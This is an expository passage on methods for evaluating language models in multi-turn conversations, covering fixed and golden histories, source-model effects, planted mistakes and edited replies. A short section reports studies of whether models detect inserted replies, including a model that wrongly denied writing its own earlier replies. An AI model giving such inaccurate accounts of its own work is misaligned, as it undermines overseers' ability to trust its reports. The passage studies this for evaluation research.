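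An experiment in *MT-Eval* shows why repetition would help. *MT-Eval* inserted six unrelated turns into Refinement dialogues, either before the document or between the document and the user's instructions. The turns lowered the four open models' average score by 0.14 points in the first position and by 0.80 in the second. The distance to the relevant text mattered more than the amount of irrelevant text, and a reply that repeats a fact shortens that distance.

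The models varied widely in how much they depended on this help. For seven of the 17, including both GPT models, both Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, removing GPT-5.5's replies lowered the score by less than four points or raised it. For the other ten, it lowered the score by between 11 and 36 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 45.1 with the replies and 16.6 without them. The strongest models could usually manage without this help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.6 without any replies, 53.8 with GPT-5.5's and 48.5 with its own.

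If a test is meant to show whether a model remembers the cat, a curated reply that mentions pet safety at turn 20 gives away part of the answer, even though a careful annotator would approve of it. The model then has to remember an explicit rule for 25 turns instead of a hint for 43. A writer can avoid this by keeping the key fact out of the curated replies, but this makes the assistant in the history seem less attentive. Ye and colleagues avoid it in their main test by letting each model write its own replies for this task. They fix the assistant's replies in only two of their six kinds of task: locating objects and working out what a word refers to.

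### Does the lowest-score rule cancel the copying?

MT-Bench-101 scores a dialogue by its worst reply, partly to stop models from raising their scores by copying the golden replies. Whether this works depends on which dialogues go wrong at later turns.

Suppose a failed reply scores 3 and any other reply scores 9. A model fails 40% of the time at turn 1, when it has no example to copy. Without examples it would fail 20% of the time at each later turn, but the golden replies reduce this to 10% and then 5%. If failures at different turns are independent, the expected scores for a four-turn dialogue are:

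| | Failures at turns 1 to 4 | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without copying | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| With copying | 40%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Copying raises the mean score by 0.6 points and the lowest score by 1.1. Using the lowest score gives lower results overall, but copying still gives an advantage, because each failure the model avoids at a later turn removes one chance of a low score.

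Suppose instead that the model fails at a later turn only in dialogues where it has already failed at turn 1. The expected lowest score is then 6.6 with or without copying, so the rule works perfectly, but only because it ignores turns 2 to 4. The multi-turn test therefore produces a single-turn score, based on a turn where the history is just the user's first message and is the same in a golden-context test as in a live conversation.

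Real dialogues will fall somewhere between these cases. In the three tasks where Bai and colleagues saw a steady rise, scoring starts at turn 1, so the lowest score will often be the first and later turns will add little. Publishing the score for each turn would keep the information from those later turns. A tester could also score the same turn on a golden history and on a user-only one, as Ye and colleagues did with GPT-5.5's replies. The difference would show how much the model gained from the replies, with the effects of examples and restated facts combined.

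## Does it matter who wrote the history?

A shared history may favour some models over others, depending on who wrote it. Ye and colleagues had 17 models continue from GPT-5.5's replies, and GPT-5.5 was one of the 17. TurnFlow, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on whether the *source model* (the model that wrote the assistant's replies) affects the results.

### Handing one model's conversation to another

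TurnFlow has 490 scenarios in which a simulated user's requirements change or pile up. In one, the owner of a small bakery that has two part-time employees and takes in about $8,000 a month describes a modest partnership with a nearby coffee shop. The owner then adds daily 6 am deliveries, a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes, and finally asks for a rollout plan. A model should point out that the bakery can't do all this, and it fails if it gives a timetable without raising the problem. A language model picks out the relevant statements in the last reply, and fixed rules turn them into a pass or a fail. Nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of the current scenarios.

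The transfer experiment used an earlier version of the scenarios. Chen and colleagues looked for cases that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. They then gave each model the other's conversation, either as the whole history, so that it wrote only the last reply, or as the user's messages alone, so that it wrote every reply. As a control, models reused their own conversations.

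| What the model received | Failing models that passed on a passing model's conversation | Passing models that failed on a failing model's conversation | Verdicts that changed when a model reused its own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| The user's messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |

A whole history could influence the next model's reply. If the assistant has already warned the bakery owner about staffing, the next model only has to repeat the warning, but if it has welcomed every addition, the natural next step is to offer a timetable.

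The effect of the user's messages alone is more surprising, because the tested model writes all the replies. TurnFlow's simulated user chooses each next step based on what the assistant has just said. It may correct the assistant, supply a missing fact, point out a contradiction or move on to a bigger request. The recorded messages therefore still reflect the source model's behaviour after its replies are removed, so replaying them doesn't make a test neutral.

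### Only the disagreements

The smallest sample that fits all four transfer rates is 48 pairs of conversations in each direction, with 30, 29, 22 and 26 changed verdicts. With 48 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is too wide to establish that a whole history changes more verdicts than the user's messages do. But the gap between the transfer rates and the control is much too large to be chance.

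The rates are higher than they would be across a whole test because the experiment includes only scenarios where the two models' verdicts disagree. If two models disagree on 30% of scenarios and 60% of those verdicts change, those changes make up 18% of all verdicts. Verdicts could also change in the excluded scenarios, where both models passed or both failed. For example, a model that passed in its own conversation might fail when continuing another model's successful one.

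The selection also lets luck affect the results. Suppose a model passes a scenario half the time, depending on how the conversation goes. If a tester picks out its failures and runs those conversations again, half will turn into passes without any change of source model. The control shows that luck in the last reply hardly matters, and neither does luck in the model's other replies once the user's messages are fixed, but it doesn't cover luck in the user's messages. A very clear statement of the bakery's limits by the simulated user in one conversation could help any model pass, whichever model took part in the recording.

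A stricter control would give a model that failed a scenario a recording of another of its own conversations, in which it passed the same scenario. If that changed as many verdicts as a rival's recording, the cause would be how the conversation went, not which model was in it. A fixed history would still not be neutral, because its outcome would still influence the verdict, but testers would have less reason to worry about which model produced it.

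### Similar averages, different verdicts

Chen and colleagues also compared three methods on 200 matched cases. The pass rate was 36.5% with the live simulated user, 35.0% with replayed user turns and 32.5% with final-turn scoring on a fixed history. The highest and lowest rates differ by eight cases, which could be chance. A tester who saw only these averages might conclude that the methods are interchangeable.

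Average pass rates can match even when many individual verdicts change, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose the source model and the tested model each pass 73 of 200 scenarios in their own conversations, including 30 that only the source model passes and 30 that only the tested model passes. If the tested model instead continues from the source model's whole histories, it would gain about 19 passes and lose about 18 at the rates found in the transfer experiment. Its total would go from 73 to about 74, although about 37 of its verdicts would change.

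The changes cancel only because the two models are equally good. Let *p* be the tested model's pass rate in its own conversations and *q* the source's. Suppose that a share *f* of the verdicts on which they disagree switch to the source's verdict, in either direction, and that no others change. The tested model gains *f* times the scenarios that only the source passed and loses *f* times those that only it passed. The difference between those two groups is *q* − *p*, so the new pass rate is

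$$p' = p + f\,(q - p)$$

With an *f* of 0.6, the history moves the model's score 60% of the way towards the source's. Two models that pass 30% and 50% of scenarios in their own conversations would score 48% and 56% on the histories of a source that passes 60%. The models keep their order, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. Curating the histories until the source always passes (*q* = 1) would raise the scores to 72% and 80% but leave the gap at 8 points. Real models won't follow the formula exactly, but *MT-Eval* and Ye and colleagues both found this kind of narrowing.

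The models' ranking can change if they differ in *f*. If the weaker model follows the history 90% of the time and the stronger one 30% of the time, the weaker model scores higher on histories from the source that passes 60%, by 57% to 53%, because it follows the history more often.

### Every pairing of nine models

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models, whether or not the two disagreed. One model wrote all the assistant's replies except the last, and another wrote the last one. They compared the second model's score with the score it got when it had written the earlier replies itself. They used 200 conversations from CoQA, cut to ten questions each, and 200 from Multi-IF, a three-turn test that adds instructions about things like length, format and required words. Programs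 scored both tests, without an LLM judge.

Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 changed the score significantly on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the history, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 when GPT-5-nano had written it. These shifts are much smaller than the transfer rates in TurnFlow, as expected, because they are averages over all conversations.

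Thirteen of the 18 significant changes on Multi-IF occurred in two receiving models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored higher with every other model's history than with their own. Most of the benefit seems to have come from removing their own replies, and less from which model wrote the replacements.

Khraishi and colleagues then split each change into two parts: the source model's average influence on the models that continue from its histories, and the receiving model's average response to histories it didn't write. Together they account for 70% of the variation between pairings on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

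When every model gets the same history, the source's influence cancels out of a comparison between two models to the extent that it raises or lowers all scores alike. But models also differ in how they respond to histories they didn't write, and that difference remains in the comparison. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano scored 7.8 points higher on other models' histories than on its own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.2 points lower, so the gap between them was about 12 points smaller.

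The remaining variation is partly noise and partly due to particular sources suiting particular models. On CoQA, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 73.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 75.1 when GPT-5-nano had written the history. With the same passages and questions but a history written by Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek scored 76.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 75.5. Differences of two points are within the margin of error, but the order of these two models on a leaderboard would have depended on the source.

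The form in which a model receives someone else's work can matter too. In *AgentBaton* (2026), one model takes over a half-finished computing task from another. When a cheaper model had started the task, a more capable one generally did as well or better if it received the earlier work as a log file rather than as conversation history. When the cheaper model took over, work by GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 usually helped it more as conversation history, but results with GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed. This may be because GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning is not visible.

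### Do models notice that the replies aren't theirs?

Testers don't normally tell a model that somebody else wrote the earlier replies. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), for example, the second model receives the first one's replies as plain text, with no message about the change. If models can still detect that the replies aren't their own, they might respond differently than they would in a real conversation.

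Some evidence suggests that a model processes its own writing differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model predicted the next word with more confidence when reading its own answer than when reading any other model's. The effect grew with model size and was almost absent in the smallest models tested. It was absent in a version of one model not yet trained as an assistant. All of these were open models well behind the best of the time. G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after inserted text isn't the same as its natural behaviour, which complicates evaluation. If a model is tested on histories it wrote, it reads more predictable text than its rivals do, although more confident predictions don't necessarily make for better answers.

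Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, examined how a model might tell whether it wrote a reply. Claude models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced the answer with a random word and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey altered the model's internal activity to represent the random word before the answer, some models, above all Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, accepted the word as intended more often. In Opus 4.1, the same change made after the answer had no such effect. Models can therefore check a reply, to some degree, against what they were about to say. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable, and a random word is much easier to spot than a sensible paragraph.

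*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a fixed-history test. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted an earlier reply with the opposite preference and had the user ask for a final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted reply in only 9% of cases when asked about it afterwards. In another 28%, it returned to its usual preference but said it had written everything itself. Asking a model whether it noticed anything would therefore miss most of the effect on its behaviour.

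In ordinary conversations, models rarely object when a reply has been replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in existing conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 would rate a replacement as more suspicious than an original reply about four times in five.

These results are less worrying for golden contexts than for other fixed histories. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in eight models, and all of them were far more likely to return to their usual answer when the inserted reply contradicted their preference than when it matched. If a curated reply says what the model would have said, the model has no different answer to return to. The risk is greater when the reply is wrong or when the model would have chosen a different good answer.

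These figures may understate what current models can recognise, because Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in most of their tests. When Opus 4.5 could reason before judging who had written an earlier reply, its accuracy on replies that contradicted its preference rose from near chance to about 70%.

Some of the clues come from the testing software, not the writing. In one experiment, the software added hidden tags to replies by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the replies weren't its own, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. Testers can avoid this problem by checking the exact text that reaches the model. They also have reason to be cautious about what a model says it wrote, since Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the replies in a set of recorded programming tasks, including most of those from its own successful attempts.

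### What a tester can do about it

When people write the history, no model has the advantage of reading its own words, but *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of tool use in conversation, warns that models can still copy from the history. Chen and colleagues and Khraishi and colleagues used only histories written by models, so their results don't show whether human replies would make the comparison fairer. A tester could easily check this by adding CoQA's human answers as a tenth source and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

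Khraishi and colleagues used several source models and reported the results for each. Their full set of pairings takes 16,200 final replies per benchmark, but a public test could use far fewer. With three sources and 200 conversations, each tested model would write 600 replies. If one model beats another on all three sets of histories, the result probably doesn't depend on the source. An average over the three would hide a reversal like the one between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2. MultiChallenge chooses randomly among six assistants, which stops one source from dominating the test, but its single score would also hide such a reversal.

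A tester can't simply measure how a model responds to other models' histories on one test and use the result to correct its scores on another. How models responded to other models' histories on CoQA had a correlation of only about 0.2 with how they responded on Multi-IF. The influence of the models that wrote the histories was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.6, so a model whose histories help other models on one test will often help them on the next.

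If the model that wrote a history is also tested on it, its score needs a separate label, because it is the only one whose own replies are in the history. This isn't always an advantage. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano scored 6 to 13 points lower on its own history than on any other model's.

Rewriting every history in a common style has been tested only indirectly. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted replies while keeping the same preference and arguments. Claude models became much more likely to identify the replies as inserted, but rephrasing had almost no overall effect on how often models returned to their usual answer. Imitating the tested model's own style reduced detection, which fell from 9% to zero for earlier replies inserted into Opus 4.5's conversations. It also made models return to their usual answer less often, but this effect was smaller.

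Those experiments measured preferences, not benchmark scores, but they suggest that rewriting histories in a common style would hide who wrote them without removing most of their influence. If the assistant agreed to everything the bakery owner proposed, it will still have agreed in the rewritten version. On a test such as Multi-IF, rewriting could also make the earlier replies violate instructions about format and wording that they had originally followed.

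## Can planted mistakes stand in for a model's own?

A golden context contains no mistakes, so it can't show whether a model would notice, repeat or repair one. Testers can add *planted mistakes*, errors deliberately written into the assistant's replies, to measure how often models fail after a wrong reply while still giving every model the same history.

### A user who objects

MT-Bench-101 has the simplest planted mistakes. Its user objects to a wrong reply in the self-correction task and to a right one in the self-affirmation task. Neither task is a good test alone, because a model that gives in to every objection could do well on self-correction but would fail self-affirmation.

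Many models of early 2024 tended to give in. Of the 18 models in Bai and colleagues' main results, 15 scored higher on self-correction than on self-affirmation. Llama2-7B-Chat scored 8.45 on self-correction and 4.97 on self-affirmation, and GPT-3.5 scored 9.18 and 7.23. GPT-4 did about equally well on both, with 9.36 and 9.52. On self-correction alone, GPT-3.5 would have looked almost as good as GPT-4. The two tasks use different dialogues, so part of the gap may come from harder questions in the self-affirmation task. Using each question twice, once with a right reply and once with a wrong one, would rule that out.

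In both tasks, the user tells the model where to look by objecting. If the cook in the flour conversation says that 400 g seems too much, the model can redo the sum without having detected the error on its own. But a cook who doesn't know the figure is wrong will weigh out 400 g and ask for the next step. To find out whether a model catches mistakes unprompted, the tester needs a user who continues without objecting.

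### A hundred turns of addition

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted a controlled number of mistakes that the user never objects to. Their task is a running sum. The conversation opens with a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to the total so far. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The list stays in the context and the instructions never change, so the model has nothing to plan and no facts to recall. In the main experiments, the model had to give the total without any reasoning.

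In the first experiment, the models read their own earlier answers. All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect at the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on, either because the input was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

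To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' answers with prepared ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When none were wrong, the history was in effect a golden context. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length contributes to the decline, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history.

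Accuracy fell further when the history contained wrong answers, and the drop grew with their number. Larger models also showed this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises, like in-context learning, because a model continues the pattern it is given, so a history full of wrong sums leads to more wrong sums. *MT-Eval*'s random labels did similar harm. A golden-context test would have given the three largest models nearly full marks at turn 100 without revealing this weakness.

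The experiment measures whether old mistakes lead to new ones, and its scoring rule gives no credit for fixing the old ones. An answer counts as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, a model that halves a planted, incorrect total of 400 g and answers 200 g is scored as correct.

Reasoning made a large difference. When Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing a pattern. They also note that the models' chat format drops old reasoning, which may reduce the influence of earlier turns. The reasoning that the researchers read didn't refer back to earlier totals. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, because a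 total added up from scratch would not match a false total plus the new number. The planted mistakes didn't disrupt these models, but it is unclear how the models handled them.

Gemma3 models, which are not trained to reason, still showed self-conditioning when asked to think step by step. Telling models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window. Models trained to reason check themselves more often. Across seven model families, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports visible self-correction, successful or not, in roughly 21–55% of reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of other models'.

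Reasoning also makes mistakes harder to plant. If a tester changes an answer from 300 g to 400 g but leaves the working that led to 300 g, the model has to deal with a contradiction as well as a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tried using a program to write faulty working, but they then had to choose whether the error would be a wrong lookup or a wrong addition, and where to put it. When they left the working out, Gemma3 stopped writing any of its own.

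### The same wrong answer, five times

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in the conversations of newer models. The user asks for the solution to a problem, and the assistant gives a wrong one. In most of the tests, this exchange repeats up to five times. The user never says that anything is wrong, and then asks for the solution once more.

After five wrong programs, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems fell by an average of 36%. On problems about shapes, wrong answers from the assistant lowered their accuracy by 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and still lost accuracy on the shape problems, so the protection that reasoning gave Qwen3 doesn't extend to every model and task. The coding scores aren't comparable across the three models, because each was tested on problems chosen from those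 it had failed at its first attempt.

Across six benchmarks, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. Many of their errors were copies of the planted mistake. On multiple-choice science questions with four options, between 65% and 94% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the planted one after five repetitions, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy on a question before and after it had read the wrong answers, so being good at a question gave little protection.

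Few real users would ask the same question six times without comment, and a model might reasonably treat the repetition as a sign that the answer was acceptable. The running sum avoids this problem because every turn brings a new word. The two designs also measure different failures. Nam and colleagues mostly measured whether a model repeats a mistake, while Sinha and colleagues measured whether old mistakes make it more likely to get new sums wrong.

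### Mistakes with a label on them

A history of failures can help a model if something in it marks them as failures. *A-ProS* (2026) tested a system in which language models write programs, receive feedback on failed attempts and try again. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek worked together without seeing the conversation so far, 41.8% of retries failed in the same way as the previous attempt, compared with 11.8% when they could see it, including the debugging hints.

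*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting the same mistake. It used 319 half-finished tasks in which an agent, a model that acts through software tools, had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid such as a weekly plan. The mistakes were real ones made by Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. Their score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that were right at the end. The grid contained the wrong value in every condition.

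| What the history contained | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| The original record, with the mistake unmarked | 50.1% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original record and a note that named the mistake and gave the right value | 65.8% |
| A rewritten record in which the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The note helped mainly because it contained the answer. In a further test, naming the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect, while giving only the value kept most of the gain. The user objections in MT-Bench-101 can also reveal more or less of the answer, depending on whether the user says "that seems too much" or "shouldn't it be 300 g?"

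In the last row, rewriting the record made the history look correct while the grid was still wrong, and the models did worse than with the original mistake in view. In a conversation without tools, a mistake exists only in the text, so a tester can plant or remove it by editing a reply. An agent's mistake also changes files or databases, so a tester who edits an agent's golden context has to change those to match. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied a message about whether a database entry had succeeded. A success message raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 49% when the entry was there, but lowered it from 45% to 28% when it wasn't.

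### One plus one is three

Even in plain text, a mistake's effect may depend on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. One of the easiest items uses the question of what 1 + 1 is, with the error "The answer is 3." When the error was in its own reply, one model ended its turn there, but when the error was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer is 2.

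Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning on three sets of errors: wrong answers to trivial questions, mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into school maths solutions, and real mistakes by language models in harder maths solutions. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer. In the last column, the error was in the model's reply and Tsui added the word "Wait" after it.

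| Errors | In the model's reply | In the user's message | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

To summarise the gap, Tsui defines a "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

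For school maths, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The average across all models and sets was 64.5%. The models could fix most of the errors when a user made them, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In the ordinary training sets examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Training one small model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, but Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

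The main difficulty for a fixed-history test is that the error in Tsui's design was in a reply the model was still writing, so the model had to interrupt itself to correct it. In a dialogue history, the planted reply is finished, the user has spoken again, and the model starts a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

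Later results are mixed. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label on a wrong claim, from the model's own thought to another role such as a user message or a stored memory. Models then pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the rise was significant in 10 of 12 settings. This suggests that the label matters. But Nam and colleagues, who planted mistakes in finished replies, found that a user's wrong suggestion did slightly more harm than the assistant's wrong answers (39% against 37% on shapes, and 45% against 36% on coding). Their users said they thought the suggestion was correct, which may have made the models reluctant to disagree. Tsui's 64.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would overlook a mistake in an earlier turn.

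Tsui also put three small models' own mistakes in the user's message, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached the right answer for 90% of the planted school maths errors and 58% of the harder ones when they came from a user, but for only 6% of its own errors on another maths benchmark. Much of that gap must come from difficulty, since a model's own mistakes fall on the problems it finds hard, but the figure was still only 12.5% without the olympiad-level problems. Tsui treats these low rates as the minimum share of its errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. They also give testers reason to doubt that a model that corrects planted mistakes will correct its own.

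### Planting 400 grams

In the flour conversation, the tester can write 400 g into the assistant's reply at turn 2 and have a cook who hasn't noticed the mistake ask for half the batch at turn 3. A model that relies on the earlier reply answers 200 g, while one that goes back to the recipe answers 150 g and may or may not mention that the earlier figure was wrong. Mentioning it matters to a cook who has already weighed out 400 g, but an answer key that lists only 150 g would not distinguish models that point out the mistake from those that correct it silently.

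Every model gets the same planted mistake, 400 g, so the test compares their responses to it fairly. The tester can also vary the number of mistakes, planting one or nine in ten turns. If planted mistakes could be used to measure how often models A and B fail after an error (50% and 8% in the earlier example), the tester could combine these rates with the models' golden-context scores to produce that example's turn-by-turn forecast without running any live conversations.

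That forecast assumes that the planted mistakes resemble the models' own, and they may not. Some models might never double a recipe for six people but might often confuse grams with ounces, and testing them on the first mistake would reveal little about how they cope with the second. Nor does planting 400 g show how often a model would write 400 g itself, which has to be measured in unedited runs. Pakhomov and colleagues, for instance, took their half-finished tasks from 1,350 original runs, of which agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those, or 37%, the grid still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered and the software had confirmed.

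A model's own mistakes may also be harder for it to detect. A model that answered 400 g because it can't handle proportions will probably get 400 g again when it checks. If the same figure is planted in the history of a model that can handle them, that model will detect the error at once. If A fails 70% of the time after its own mistakes instead of 50%, its error rate at turn 10 is 24%, not 18%. Nam and colleagues found a related gap when they trained small models on planted mistakes. The models became much better at ignoring planted mistakes, but the training did not reliably help them correct their own wrong answers over several attempts. Ignoring a wrong answer only restores the ability the model had without it, so it doesn't help with a problem the model already couldn't solve.

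Planting also fixes in advance how mistakes are spread over conversations. Suppose A's 4% error rate on golden contexts comes entirely from one conversation in five, on subjects where it fails 20% of the time, and it makes no first mistakes in the rest. Its golden-context score is still 96%. But by turn 10 only 17% of its conversations contain an earlier mistake, compared with 31% if the risk were spread evenly across conversations. With the same 50% failure rate after a mistake, its error rate at turn 10 is 9% instead of 18%. A tester can detect this kind of clustering by looking at every-turn golden-context scores dialogue by dialogue, but can't tell from them whether one mistake of the model's own tends to bring on a run of others.

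A tester can make planted mistakes more natural by taking them from the model being tested. For their maths and coding problems, Nam and colleagues sampled several answers from each model and planted its most common wrong answer, if it had one. But each model then gets a different history, which a fixed history was supposed to prevent. As a compromise, the tester could collect wrong replies from all the models in the comparison and test every model on all of them. If model A wrongly answered 400 g and model B wrongly answered 250 g, both models would continue from each answer, and the tester could check whether each model corrects the other's mistake more often than its own.

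## Do a model's own earlier replies cause its later failures?

A model may recover more easily from a planted mistake than from one it made itself. To study a model's own mistakes, a tester can take a conversation the model had, edit one or more of its earlier replies, resend the user's messages unchanged, and compare the new ending with the old one.

In the flour conversation, the model answered 400 g at turn 2 and 200 g at turn 3. The tester could replace the 400 g reply with a neutral "Acknowledged." and ask again for half the batch. An answer of 150 g would suggest that the earlier reply caused the later mistake. If the model said 200 g again, it would more likely mean that the model can't scale a recipe.

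### A snowball fight in five messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most of these experiments use. The test splits each of 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. It then gives the other facts, at most one per message, choosing each to suit the conversation.

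Jay needs five hours, because melting reduces his gain to 12 snowballs an hour. If the melting is mentioned last, a model could already have answered three hours and would then have to abandon that answer.

The 15 models in the test scored 39% lower on average when a task arrived in pieces than when they received it whole. (The paper's introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a 28% loss, but the results for the individual models average 39%.) When the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their whole-task score, so splitting the task lost little information. Two models also translated a document a few sentences at a time, and their scores didn't fall, presumably because they could translate each part without the others.

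Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than when they received the whole task at once, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model may therefore fail a task in one conversation and pass it in the next, which complicates any experiment that reruns a conversation.

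Some of the evidence points to the models' own replies. On coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first offered a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suspect that early answers contain guesses which the model then fails to drop. But models may also jump to an answer more often on tasks they understand poorly. An experiment with two models on four of the tasks gives a better clue:

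| How the task arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with all the pieces repeated at each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a last message listing them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the bottom row, the last message contains everything the model needs, just as the single list does. The conversation before it still lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18, even though it also gave them extra attempts. That conversation contained both the user's scattered messages and the model's replies, so the comparison doesn't show which lowered the scores.

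### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged."

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* edits the model's earlier replies to isolate their effect. It runs the same kind of test on five models, including two recent ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale of 0 to 100, receiving the task in pieces lowered Luna's score by 13.7 points, Grok's by 16.4 and that of the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, by 22.4. The problem therefore persists in models newer than those of 2025.

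The researchers then created user-only histories from 2,973 finished conversations by replacing every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The same model then wrote the last reply again. The mean score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, a small gain that is probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval: 1.3 to 4.1 points).

That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calling, where the model writes commands for other software, and fell by 13.3 points on coding. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all six kinds of task, so the other four models gained about 7 on average.

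Earlier replies may help in coding because they contain a draft program that the model can extend. In function calling, the gain from removing them may be partly due to the scoring, which is based only on the last reply. A model that has already written three of four commands might add just the fourth, and the grader would mark the answer incomplete. Without its earlier replies, the model would have to write out all four.

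On the four kinds of task with right and wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain of 108 successes raised the success rate from 69% to 75%, while the outcome changed in 26% of conversations. This net gain is a better measure of the edit's benefit than the separate rates, half of failures fixed and one success in seven lost, which exaggerate it. Suppose the edit did nothing and every conversation had the same 69% chance of success each time. A rerun would then turn 69% of failures into successes and 31% of successes into failures, with no net gain.

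Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged." also shortens the history, which could itself explain the gain. To check this, the researchers repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. On 264 conversations, the single word raised the mean score by 6.9 points and the repeated word by 6.8. The researchers matched length in words rather than tokens, but the similar gains make length an unlikely explanation.

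### Most of the loss remains

The five models lost 18.6 points on average when they received the task in pieces, and replacing their replies with "Acknowledged." restored only 2.7, or about a seventh. Either the replies cause little of the loss on average, or "Acknowledged." itself lowers scores.

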